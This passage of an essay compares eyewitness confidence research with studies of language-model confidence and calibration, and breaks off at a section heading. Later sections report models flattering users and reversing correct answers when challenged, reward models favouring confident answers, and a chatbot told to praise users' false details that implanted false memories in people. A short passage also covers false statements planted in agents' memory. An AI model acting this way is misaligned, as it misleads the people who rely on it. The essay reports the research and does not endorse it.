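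The assumption of fairness matters even more. The researchers showed 30 of the lineups to 49 people who knew only the offender's description. These people picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance, and the researchers assumed the remaining lineups were fair too. But when they ran the same kind of test in a separate part of the study, the lineups were unfair on average. If innocent suspects in the main group had attracted half of all mistaken choices, as many as 17 of the 71 people identified with high confidence could have been innocent, which would reduce accuracy to 76%.

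Wixted and Mickes report new modeling that weighs against this possibility. They also compare Houston with a laboratory experiment by Ayala and colleagues, in which 6,230 people saw a mock offender at simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. The procedures were similar, but in the experiment the researchers knew who was guilty. The experiment's counts imply that if half the lineups had contained the offender, 97% of high-confidence suspect identifications would have been correct, compared with 79% of low-confidence ones. The match with Houston makes the model's estimate more believable, but because the experiment used well-chosen fillers, it can't show whether Houston did too.

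### Why hesitation is easier to interpret

Most bad lineup procedures push a witness toward the suspect or toward greater certainty. They can make her confident in the wrong man, but they are much less likely to make her hesitate over the right one. If she still hesitates, her memory probably does not match the suspect's face well. Wixted and Wells therefore argue that low initial confidence signals a risk of error under any procedure, while high initial confidence signals accuracy only under good ones. So lawyers have reason to argue about how the police ran the lineup if the witness was sure, but an identification she was unsure of is weak even if the police ran the lineup well.

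By the same reasoning, jurors should give a witness's hesitation more weight than her good view of the crime. If she said she wasn't sure, she did not have a strong match, even if she saw the offender's face for a long time, in good light, and viewed the lineup soon afterward. Thompson had deliberately studied her attacker's face, but she still took nearly five minutes to choose Cotton.

Even a low-confidence identification is some evidence that the suspect is guilty. In the pooled experiments, hesitant witnesses chose guilty suspects more often than innocent ones. If half of suspects are guilty, their 63.7% accuracy means they were about 1.8 times as likely to identify a guilty suspect as an innocent one, compared with about 33 times for the most confident witnesses. If the other evidence is strong, the suspect may well be guilty. Wixted and Wells go too far in calling every low-confidence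 identification "error prone," because in their own calculation such identifications were 94% correct when four-fifths of suspects were guilty.

A witness who chooses a filler or rejects the lineup provides evidence that the suspect is innocent. Clark and Wells estimated that when one of three witnesses identified the suspect and the other two chose fillers or nobody, the combined evidence usually pointed toward innocence. Their estimates did not account for confidence, so they don't show whether one very sure witness should outweigh two hesitant ones.

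### From group averages to one witness

Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019), in *Pitfalls in using eyewitness confidence*, accept that confident witnesses tested under pristine conditions are very accurate as a group, which many of the experiments from Brewer's own laboratory had shown. But they object to using the group figure to judge a single identification. A juror has one witness and one lineup, and they argue that it will often be impossible to know whether that lineup was fair. They also reanalyzed published data and found conditions in which the average would mislead someone judging an individual case.

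The witness may not be average either. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research by Grabman, Dodson and others in which people who were poor at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. They also cite evidence that confidence is less informative for children under 11 and for adults of 40 and over. A juror can see roughly how old a witness is, but not how well she recognizes faces. The 97% figure applies to her only if she is like the participants in the experiments in all relevant ways.

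Wixted and Wells themselves point out that defendants who go to trial are not typical of identified suspects. They imagine 10,000 people identified with high confidence, of whom 98% are guilty. All 200 innocent people go to trial, but 97% of the guilty plead guilty, leaving only 294 guilty defendants at trial. About 40% of the defendants at trial are then innocent, compared with 2% of those originally identified. With other assumptions, including that a quarter of the guilty choose a trial, the figure is only 4%. Nobody knows the true numbers, so an expert who quotes the lineup error rate in court may badly understate the risk that the defendant was misidentified.

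Berkowitz and colleagues criticize some psychologists for ignoring such limits. They quote Wixted's testimony in a 2019 New York trial, where he told the jury that confidence on the first memory test was the most important factor. He also said that 91 DNA exoneration cases had a record of the witness's first test, and that every one of those witnesses had made it clear they were not confident. Brandon Garrett, who had collected the cases, is one of the critics. By his count, 91 of the 161 wrongful-conviction trials showed at least one problem with the identification. In 34 trials a witness remembered having been unsure, in 64 a witness had first chosen a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 a witness said they had never seen the offender's face.

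Wixted's interpretation of the 91 cases has some basis, because a witness who first picks someone else can hardly have been sure about the defendant. But the other 70 trials contain no sign of early doubt, and some of those witnesses may have been certain and wrong from the start. The cases therefore don't support the 2018 claim by Wixted and colleagues that none of the mistaken witnesses had been highly confident at first.

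Berkowitz and colleagues also argue that a witness's memory may be contaminated before any lineup. In their hypothetical example, a customer punches a store clerk, who then sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for another assault and decides that this man was the attacker. The police put the man in a lineup, and the clerk confidently identifies him. The officers could follow all five rules and still record a confident mistake, because seeing the photograph was already a first test of the clerk's memory, with only one face. Eyewitness memory often determines who becomes a suspect. In 321 of 703 exonerations involving mistaken eyewitnesses (46%), it first drew police attention to the innocent person.

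Police do not always follow even the five rules. In a commentary on Wixted and Wells's review, Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan found that some of the rules were commonly followed in US agencies and others were not, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. They asked how to interpret a lineup that meets only some of them. As recently as 2001, no US jurisdiction used double-blind lineups, and Wixted and Wells say that their conclusions do not apply without qualification to places that have not reformed. The National Policing Institute, discussing a 2025 research project, says that police policy and practice do not always match the evidence.

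### When some of the conditions fail

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund answer that breaking a lineup rule does not make confidence worthless. Wixted and Wells showed that confidence predicts accuracy in pristine lineups, but they did not show that it does so only in pristine lineups. Mickes and colleagues cite an experiment in which suspect identifications were 93% correct whether or not witnesses were cautioned that the offender might be absent. The researchers did not collect confidence in those two conditions, so the result shows only that omitting the caution need not reduce overall accuracy. A meta-analysis by the same group suggests that the caution makes people less willing to choose anyone but has little effect on the accuracy of their choices.

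In a study relevant to double-blind testing, Clark and colleagues had lineup administrators steer witnesses toward the suspect. Witnesses who identified a guilty suspect were as confident as they would have been without steering, while those who identified an innocent one were less confident. Confidence therefore still helped separate right choices from wrong ones, perhaps because witnesses who chose an innocent suspect could tell that the face was not a good match. The experiment tested pressure to choose, and praise after the choice affects confidence differently.

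Mickes and colleagues make a similar argument about unfair lineups. In the experiments that Wixted and Wells reviewed, accuracy generally still rose with confidence, about as steeply as in fair lineups, but reached a lower maximum. Mickes and colleagues conclude that jurors who ignored confidence whenever police broke a rule would be discarding some of their best evidence. They also note that the rules change. Around 2011 many researchers would have required police to show the faces one at a time, but by 2017 the US Department of Justice was suggesting that this might make identifications less accurate.

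This is a good argument against ignoring confidence, but it does not show that the 97% figure holds in biased lineups. For the person identified, how accurate the most confident witnesses are matters more than how steeply accuracy rises with confidence, and in Wetmore's biased lineups one in five of the suspects identified with complete confidence was innocent. Bias can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Mickes and colleagues count the experiment with the altered photograph among those with a strong link, whereas Wixted and Wells describe the link there as weaker than in fair lineups.

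Studies of showups test the argument in a less favorable setting, where police present a single person to the witness, with no fillers. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* examined files from two US law enforcement agencies and found that more confident identifications generally went with stronger evidence from other sources. That evidence was not meaningfully stronger at the highest level of confidence than at the second-highest. It is also an imperfect measure of guilt, because police may search harder for other evidence after a confident identification.

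Response speed may help separate confident witnesses who are right from those who are wrong. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* describes an experiment with both lineups and showups. Confidence indicated accuracy better than speed did, and identifications that were both confident and fast were the most trustworthy. This partly answers Sauer and colleagues, since officers can record a witness's response time as well as their statement. But response time would not reveal that a suspect stood out in a lineup, and a witness might choose him quickly for that reason.

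### Poor views and recent evidence

Police can't control how well a witness saw the crime. Signal detection theory suggests that a poor view should make confident identifications rarer but not less accurate, as long as witnesses realize that their memory is weak. Most of the evidence that Wixted and Wells reviewed fits this prediction. High-confidence accuracy was about the same whether witnesses saw the offender for 5 seconds or 90, and whether they were tested immediately or a week later. It also held up when the offender carried a weapon or was of a different race from the witness. However, in an experiment on distance that used single faces rather than lineups, high-confidence accuracy fell to about 70% at the longest distances.

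More exceptions have appeared since. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, list studies in which high-confidence accuracy fell when the offender was far away or when several viewing conditions were poor at once. They count anything below 95% as a failure because Wixted and Wells had called confident witnesses "remarkably accurate." Some of the disagreement is about that standard. In one case, children aged 4 to 6 were 87% correct at high confidence, and those aged 7 to 9 were 91% correct. Winsor and colleagues described both groups as highly accurate, but Moore and colleagues say neither group was remarkably accurate.

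In Moore and colleagues' own experiment, 842 children and 213 adults wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a theft in which the two culprits were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Memory was poor in every age group, even after the longer view. The researchers conclude that high confidence did not indicate high accuracy, but this result comes from the children, because too few adults made high-confidence identifications to plot the relationship for them. If the theory is right, confident adults should be rare when memory is this weak, but the experiment can't show whether those few are accurate.

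Wixted and Mickes find that witnesses with poor views made far fewer high-confidence identifications in both the Houston data and Ayala's experiment, but that those few were still highly accurate. They leave open what happens when the view is extremely bad. High-confidence identifications should become less accurate at some point, because a witness can adjust her confidence for a poor view only if she knows how much it has damaged her memory, and people know this only imperfectly.

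Expert opinion has nevertheless shifted toward Wixted and Wells. *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2024) found that experts now acknowledge the potential value of initial confidence from a properly run lineup, whereas earlier experts believed that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy. Loftus, one of Berkowitz's co-authors, remains unpersuaded by Wixted's broader claims, saying in BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* that he overstates the accuracy of memory.

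In *Eyewitness suspect identification*, Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues (2025) offer six claims as an emerging consensus but caution that not all are firmly established. One co-author is Kimberley Wade, whose earlier work Berkowitz and colleagues had cited when raising serious doubts about applying this research to real cases. The group agrees that the link between confidence and accuracy depends on how police selected the suspect, how they designed and ran the lineup, and when the witness stated her confidence. None of the five pristine conditions covers suspect selection.

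## What raises confidence without raising accuracy

The timing of a witness's confidence statement matters because her confidence can change after she has chosen someone, even though the accuracy of her choice is already fixed. Wells and Bradfield showed in 1998 that one friendly remark is enough to change a witness's confidence.

In one experiment, participants watched a video of a gunman and then picked someone from a lineup. The gunman was not in it, so every choice was wrong. The experimenters told some participants, selected at random, "Good, you identified the suspect." They told others that the suspect was a different person in the lineup, and told the rest nothing. Then they asked each participant how certain they had been when they made their choice.

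Participants who heard the praise remembered being more certain than those who heard nothing, and participants who heard the correction remembered being less certain. *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) reports that those who heard the praise also recalled having a better view of the culprit, paying closer attention and deciding more easily. All the groups saw the same video and lineup, so the feedback must have caused the differences.

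*The Eyewitness Post-Identification Feedback Effect 15 Years Later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014) combined 20 published studies with about 7,000 participants in total. According to slides on the meta-analysis in the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, confirming feedback raised witnesses' remembered certainty by 0.98 standard deviations. This puts the average witness who received it above roughly 84% of those who received no feedback. Confirming feedback raised willingness to testify by the same amount, and raised witnesses' ratings of their view and attention by about half a standard deviation.

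*Pre-Feedback Eyewitness Statements* (Smalarz, 2015) reports the same result in a form closer to what a juror would hear. Among mistaken witnesses, 29% of those who received feedback reported at least 80% confidence, compared with 6% of those who did not.

The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, Wright and Skagerberg (2007) questioned 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom before and after telling them whether they had identified the suspect or a filler. Before the witnesses learned the result, several of their answers reliably distinguished those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler. Learning the result changed what they reported.

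### Why the link with accuracy weakens

Praise raises the confidence of accurate witnesses less than that of mistaken ones. Suppose accurate witnesses average 70% confidence and mistaken ones 50%, and praise adds 5 points to the first group and 20 to the second. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, so confidence becomes a much weaker guide to who is right. If praise raised both groups' confidence equally, the gap would stay the same, and a juror who knew about the praise could adjust by requiring more confidence.

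Accurate witnesses may change their confidence less because they have better evidence of their own. When a face strongly matches a witness's memory, she has a reason to be sure before anyone else speaks. A witness with a weak match has more use for outside information and more room to move up the confidence scale.

Smalarz and Wells tested in 2014 whether giving witnesses confirming feedback affects how well other people judge their testimony. Observers watched videos of witnesses and judged whether each had identified the right person. When witnesses had received no feedback, observers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. When witnesses had received confirming feedback, observers believed about 63% of each group. However, in a further experiment for Smalarz's dissertation, feedback did not impair observers' ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.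 The evidence that feedback raises witnesses' confidence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it impairs observers' judgment.

### Why witnesses forget their doubts

Jennifer Thompson later wrote that she had been completely confident when she looked at the photographs. Wells and Bradfield propose that witnesses usually store no separate memory of how sure they felt. When asked, they infer it from what they now know. A witness who believes she picked the right man concludes that she must have been sure and must have seen him well. In an experiment published in 1999, the two researchers had witnesses think privately for three minutes about their confidence, view and attention before hearing any feedback. This largely removed the feedback's effect on their answers, presumably because they then had an earlier opinion to remember.

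Wells and colleagues tested whether delaying feedback protects witnesses from its effects. Their 253 students had watched a man drop a bomb down an air shaft and then picked an innocent person from a lineup. Some heard feedback immediately and others 48 hours later. Confirming feedback distorted their memories just as much after the delay, which the researchers had not expected. If a few minutes of thought protect a witness, perhaps the students did not spend the two days thinking about how sure they had been. Disconfirming feedback, which had lowered remembered certainty in the original experiment, had no clear effect this time.

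The result matters because the police can delay feedback but rarely prevent it. Even if an officer reveals nothing at the lineup, a witness can infer that she chose the suspect when prosecutors charge him. She is also unlikely to notice the influence. In the 1998 experiment, most witnesses denied that feedback had affected their reported confidence, and Wixted and Wells report that those who denied it were influenced as much as those who admitted it. Asking a witness at trial whether the police swayed her is therefore a poor way to find out.

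### Influence without a remark

An officer who keeps to a neutral script can still raise a witness's confidence. In *Lineup Administrators' Expectations*, Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) randomly assigned 104 psychology students to 52 witness-interviewer pairs. Each witness watched a video of a theft, and the interviewer then showed the witness a photo lineup. The thief was never in the lineup, but some interviewers had been led to believe he was in a particular position. The others had no information about his position.

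The interviewers had instructions to follow a script exactly. Yet witnesses who chose the person their interviewer expected were much more confident than witnesses whose interviewer expected nobody in particular. Videotapes showed that the interviewers' tone and body language after the choice varied with their expectations. All of the interviewers believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none.

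This influence is difficult to fix with training or good intentions, since the interviewers had no stake in the outcome and did not know they were exerting it. It is the main reason for double-blind lineups, but only 31% of the 1,377 US police agencies in a survey published in 2013 used them. Double-blind lineups may not always be enough either. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) offers what it calls a proof of concept that administrator influence can contaminate the evidence they produce.

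Garrioch's earlier thesis, *By George, I Think You've Got It* (1997), studied 91 pairs. Witnesses who chose the interviewer's suspect were more confident than those who chose a similar-looking person. Part of that difference could come from interviewers discouraging the second group, so a neutral comparison group like the one in the 2001 experiment is important.

### Rehearsal and other witnesses

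Preparing for trial can inflate confidence too. Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981), in *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*, staged a theft in front of 80 unsuspecting people, then showed them a picture lineup. A "prosecutor" briefed half of those who identified someone, suggesting that they rehearse answers to possible cross-examination questions. The briefed witnesses were more confident, mostly because of an increase among those who had identified the wrong person, and confidence no longer predicted accuracy. Only 38 witnesses, split among four groups, were cross-examined, so the experiment is weak evidence that the link between confidence and accuracy disappears completely.

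Wixted and Wells suggest that rehearsal makes a memory more vivid and easier to retrieve, and that people mistake this ease for truth. The prosecutor in the experiment did nothing improper, because lawyers are allowed to prepare witnesses. A witness who rehearses may only be trying to give clear answers.

Witnesses also influence one another's confidence. In 1994, Luus and Wells staged a theft in front of pairs of people, then told each person whom the other had supposedly identified. Those who heard that their partner had chosen the same face became more confident, while those who heard that their partner had chosen someone else, or nobody, became less confident. In court, two witnesses who each sound more confident because of the other look like independent sources, so a juror who is impressed by both their agreement and their certainty counts the same evidence twice.

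### Agreement and pushback in a chat

For a language model, the closest equivalent of "Good, you identified the suspect" is a user saying the answer is correct. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this on several small and medium-sized open-weight models. After a model answered a short factual question, Tran asked again, agreed, said the answer was wrong, or supplied a different answer, and then compared four measures of confidence.

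The user's agreement almost never changed an answer. Tran measured the probability that one model assigned to its answer being true, and agreement barely changed it. That model's stated confidence tended to fall as the conversation went on, whatever the user wrote. These results show no increase comparable to the one standard deviation by which praise raises witnesses' confidence.

Supplying an answer had a large effect, whether or not the answer was right. In each full-size comparison, a message containing the correct answer led the models to correct at least four times as many errors as agreement or asking again did. The models often switched from a right answer to a plausible wrong one when a message supplied it. A challenge that supplied no answer, such as "I think that's wrong", made the models change correct answers more often without correcting many wrong ones.

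When a detective asked Thompson whether she was sure, she became "positive." The same question tends to have the opposite effect on a model. Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). These results date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rate may not hold for current models, but they still show that a user can't treat a reversal as evidence that the first answer was wrong.

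In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models by studying attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. After "Are you sure?", a distinct set of heads suppressed the model's original correct answer in favor of a new one. So the question changed how the model used the information it already had, without supplying any new evidence about the answer.

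Neutral follow-up questions have less consistent effects. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to elaborate on their own answers over five turns, expecting their stated confidence to rise. Claude's average confidence fell by about 3 percentage points, and the other two models' averages hardly changed. These averages come from only 15 questions per model, a third of which had no single correct answer. The experiment doesn't support the idea that models generally become more confident when they elaborate on their own answers, but it is too small to rule it out.

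### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. In a June 2026 study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models multiple-choice questions with one of the four options already given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation in one version and in the user's turn in the other. They tested every option this way, right or wrong.

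The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than in the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of "true," 18 when the models gave a percentage, and 27 when the models chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high." GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Only one option could be right, so confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, for answers in the model's own turn, compared with 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn.

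Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias." They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it would have given only if it were confident. Their account closely resembles Wells and Bradfield's explanation of why witnesses misremember their doubts, since in both cases confidence comes from the existence of an answer. But the models had not chosen most of these answers. The researchers inserted them, including three wrong options for every question, so the experiment shows the effect of where an answer appears, not of having made a decision.

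The percentage question also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which could explain some of the difference. The effect on that question was only 1.5 points for the larger Llama model, but 35 points for the larger Qwen model.

Models can show both ownership bias and a tendency to give way when a user objects. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* notes that Kumaran and colleagues found in 2025 that models were overconfident in their first answers and then overreacted to contradiction. Users may therefore see too much confidence unless they object, in which case they may see too little.

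### Training that rewards certainty

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the six models before and after the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also rose by 0.13. Putting the questions in a chat format increased the error by another 0.03.

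One likely cause is the reward model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer and whose scores guide the training. Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often score confident responses more highly whether or not they are right, so a chatbot trained on those scores learns to sound sure. Xiao and colleagues suggest a second cause, which is that the training concentrates probability on the preferred response and neglects alternatives that might be correct. The comparison of the six models can't show how much each cause contributes, because their developers had also trained them on example conversations.

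*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that people value truthfulness in principle, but their preferences can also reward agreement. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, training a model to agree with users raised its calibration error by only 0.006, which could easily be chance. A model can learn to flatter its users without its probabilities becoming much less accurate, at least after a short period of training.

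### When feedback is truthful

Wells and Bradfield praised witnesses for mistakes. Accurate feedback should work better, because someone who learns which answers were wrong can become more careful. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested this in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (July 2026), using six open models and a task from research on human memory. Each model worked through a list of word pairs, in which either the researchers supplied both words or the model made up the second. Later in the conversation, the model had to identify the source of each second word and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the conversations, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right.

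Without feedback, the models were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by 0.06 points on the six-point scale, and feedback reversed this difference without changing its size. With 72,000 answers, the reversal is statistically reliable, but both differences are so small that confidence was nearly useless for judging whether an answer was right.

On the shorter lists, feedback made Llama 3.3 better at telling its own words from the researchers', but its wrong answers then usually had higher confidence than its right ones (AUROC 0.34). Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to differences in the model's confidence about the two kinds of word, not to worse judgment within each kind.

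These results differ from the eyewitness effect in two ways. Feedback lowered the models' confidence overall, and it was about earlier answers, whereas a praised witness receives feedback on the same identification she is rating. Both sets of experiments found a weaker link between confidence and accuracy, though this was clearer in the witnesses.

### What a new conversation removes

Unlike a witness's memory, a chatbot's weights normally stay the same during a conversation. The user's earlier messages affect the next answer because the software sends them to the model again with each new question. If the user opens a new conversation without them, the model starts from the same point as before. The old conversation also preserves the model's first answer and any confidence it stated, so nobody has to ask the model to recall them.

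Starting a new conversation removes the influence of the previous one, but it doesn't correct an error that comes from training. Tran collected 81 wrong answers that one model had repeated when asked a second time. A new conversation corrected none of them, and asking repeatedly in the same conversation corrected two. Giving the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95%, depending on the wording, but a user can do this only if they already know the answer. Overconfidence from preference training also persists across conversations, because they all use the same weights. Training therefore resembles the witness's altered memory more closely than a user's messages do.

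Some AI systems store notes about a user or a task and add them to later conversations, so even a new conversation may contain earlier information. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers put false statements in such a memory, the systems changed 82 of 1,064 answers to multiple-choice questions. One model changed more than a third of its answers on cybersecurity, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed fewer than 1% in any subject.

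### When the chatbot questions the witness

The influence can also run from AI to people. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Their co-author Elizabeth Loftus had shown in earlier experiments that leading questions can alter memory. A control group went straight to a memory test. The other participants first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, through a written survey, a scripted chatbot, or a chatbot that used a language model.

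One misleading question mentioned a car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. The researchers had instructed the language model to agree, so if a participant accepted the false detail, it told them they were correct, praised their attention and elaborated on the car. Participants then took the memory test and repeated it a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details they remembered as real.

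| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, people questioned by the language model had more than three times as many false memories as the control group, who weren't questioned. After a week, the ratio fell to less than two because the control group's memories had become worse. The language model also produced about a third more false memories on the first day than the scripted chatbot, which asked the same questions without the praise.

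Participants questioned by the language model were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and they remained more confident a week later. Their confidence in true memories was no higher, much as praise affects accurate witnesses less than mistaken ones. On the first day, their confidence in false memories was not significantly higher than that of the survey or scripted groups, so the misleading questions alone may have raised confidence, while the praise mainly added false memories. A week later, the language model group was significantly more confident than the scripted group, so the praise may have helped the confidence last.

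A companion study, *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), found that images and videos edited with AI could also implant false memories. The title of a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, listed in *Pander Score* (2026), gives its result: "Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence." According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the effects of agreement depend on the task and on how a chatbot expresses it, so more agreement does not always make people trust the chatbot more.

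## Whether a language model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy

Researchers can learn how confident a witness is only by asking her or watching how she decides. With a language model, they can also record the probability it assigned to each answer. They can therefore compare the model's stated confidence with both that probability and whether the answer was right.

### One question, three confidence values

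Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested models on trivia questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options were (1) Linus Pauling, (2) Michael Sugeno, (3) Kazuo Tanaka and (4) "Golden Gate," and the right answer is Sugeno. Researchers could measure a model's confidence in that answer in three ways, shown here with invented figures.

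Researchers could calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. For a question with four options numbered 1 to 4, the model might give the token "2" a probability of 0.72, "3" a probability of 0.064, and "1" and "4" 0.008 each just before answering. The remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that aren't valid answers. Dividing 0.72 by 0.80, the total for the four options, gives a confidence of 0.90 in "2".

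Such probabilities are often too extreme. A correction called temperature scaling pulls the options closer together:

calibrated confidence = p^(1/τ) ÷ Σ p^(1/τ)

Here p is an option's rescaled probability, and the sum covers all four options. Researchers choose τ so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues needed a τ of 4.1, which would cut the 0.90 to 0.45.

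When a question isn't multiple choice, researchers often average the probabilities of all the tokens in the model's answer, which partly measures how predictable the wording is. Suppose the model answers with a six-token sentence in which five routine tokens each have a probability of 0.98 and the token that determines the name has a probability of 0.40. The average is 0.88, even though whether the answer is correct depends on the token with a probability of 0.40.

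They could also ask the question ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks each token. If it answers Sugeno eight times and Tanaka twice, its confidence in Sugeno is 0.80. This works even when the company hides the model's probabilities, but it costs ten times as much to run.

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence. It might write "85%" next to its answer, or give a percentage later, when they show it the question and its answer again. If it writes "probably" instead, researchers have to convert the word into a number, usually by asking people what probability it suggests to them.

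Researchers call all of these figures the model's confidence, but a reader who would probably check an answer marked 45% might not check one marked 85%.

### Which value to trust

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared repeated sampling with two ways of asking a model for its confidence. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 general-knowledge questions, and both models answered more than 90% correctly. In the table, a higher AUROC means that confidence better separates correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower calibration error means that confidence is closer to actual accuracy.

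| Method | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek calibration error | Claude AUROC | Claude calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Asked for afterwards | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so the order of the first two rows could easily be chance. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones less well in both models, because all three extra answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude's. More sampling may not fix this, since repeated answers from one model, like repeated statements from one witness, can share the same error.

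Stated confidence also depended on the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence, in one version asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Depending on the model and the wording, 4 to 9% of answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold.

Scoring mistakes can also look like overconfidence. The scoring program marked four correct DeepSeek answers and three correct Claude answers as wrong, for example because a name appeared in a slightly different form. The researchers found these errors by inspecting every answer marked wrong. Checking the answers marked right as carefully might have lowered the models' measured accuracy a little.

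*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, from November 2026, reports a different order of calibration for 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which answered multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten samples, then hedges, then stated percentages. The models tended to state percentages in multiples of five, and sometimes stated less than 25% confidence in their chosen answer, which is lower than the chance of guessing correctly among four options.

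When the researchers removed the answer options, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities, but both were poorly calibrated. The calibration error was 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for the average token probability, while a model that always said "50%" would have an error of at most 0.5.

Asking models to express confidence in words also made their probabilities less well calibrated. Calibration error averaged 0.11 when the model only had to choose an option and 0.28 when its answer also included a verbal expression of confidence. Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages, although the difference from French was not statistically significant. The link between language and calibration remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

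These results don't necessarily contradict Meyer and colleagues', because they came from smaller models and different questions. Both comparisons show that a finding about one kind of confidence can't be assumed to apply to another.

### Harder questions, similar confidence

The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit of five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On a difficult test with up to ten options per question, the models answered 16 to 29% correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities for the same questions.

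In one audit, Llama 3.2 3B's token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.085, while its stated confidence had an error of 0.625. On four easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse. The audit therefore doesn't show that small models always overstate their confidence by 60 points, and it provides little evidence about large models.

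With one wording of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence score in fewer than 1% of its answers on a news-classification test. An average of only those scores would cover a small and possibly unusual part of the model's output.

Question difficulty probably explains much of the contrast with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. A model that always states about 90% confidence will look well calibrated when it gets 92% of questions right and severely overconfident when it gets 20% right, so good results on easy questions don't show that either model would lower its confidence on hard ones.

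Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, measured how much models' confidence falls when their accuracy falls. They generated yes-or-no reasoning questions whose answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points on average. People who answered a sample of the questions overestimated theirs by only 4 points, thinking they had got 70% right when they had got 66%.

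People were right 81% of the time when they were completely sure, about as often as GPT-4o. But a 10-point drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 5 points for people and about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1. So if one of these models was right 80% of the time when it said it was 100% confident, it would be right only about 55% of the time when it said 90%.

Someone who reads a model's stated 90% confidence as they would a friend's would miss a serious warning that the answer may be wrong. Wixted and Wells similarly argued that hesitant witnesses' doubts are more reliable than other witnesses' certainty. The exact slopes relating confidence to accuracy were measured on models that companies have since replaced, but anyone with a set of marked answers can measure the slope for a current model.

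People also can't easily use how hard they find a question to predict whether a model will be unsure. Across Sun and colleagues' questions, people's average confidence correlated with the models' at only .08.

### Before and after a task

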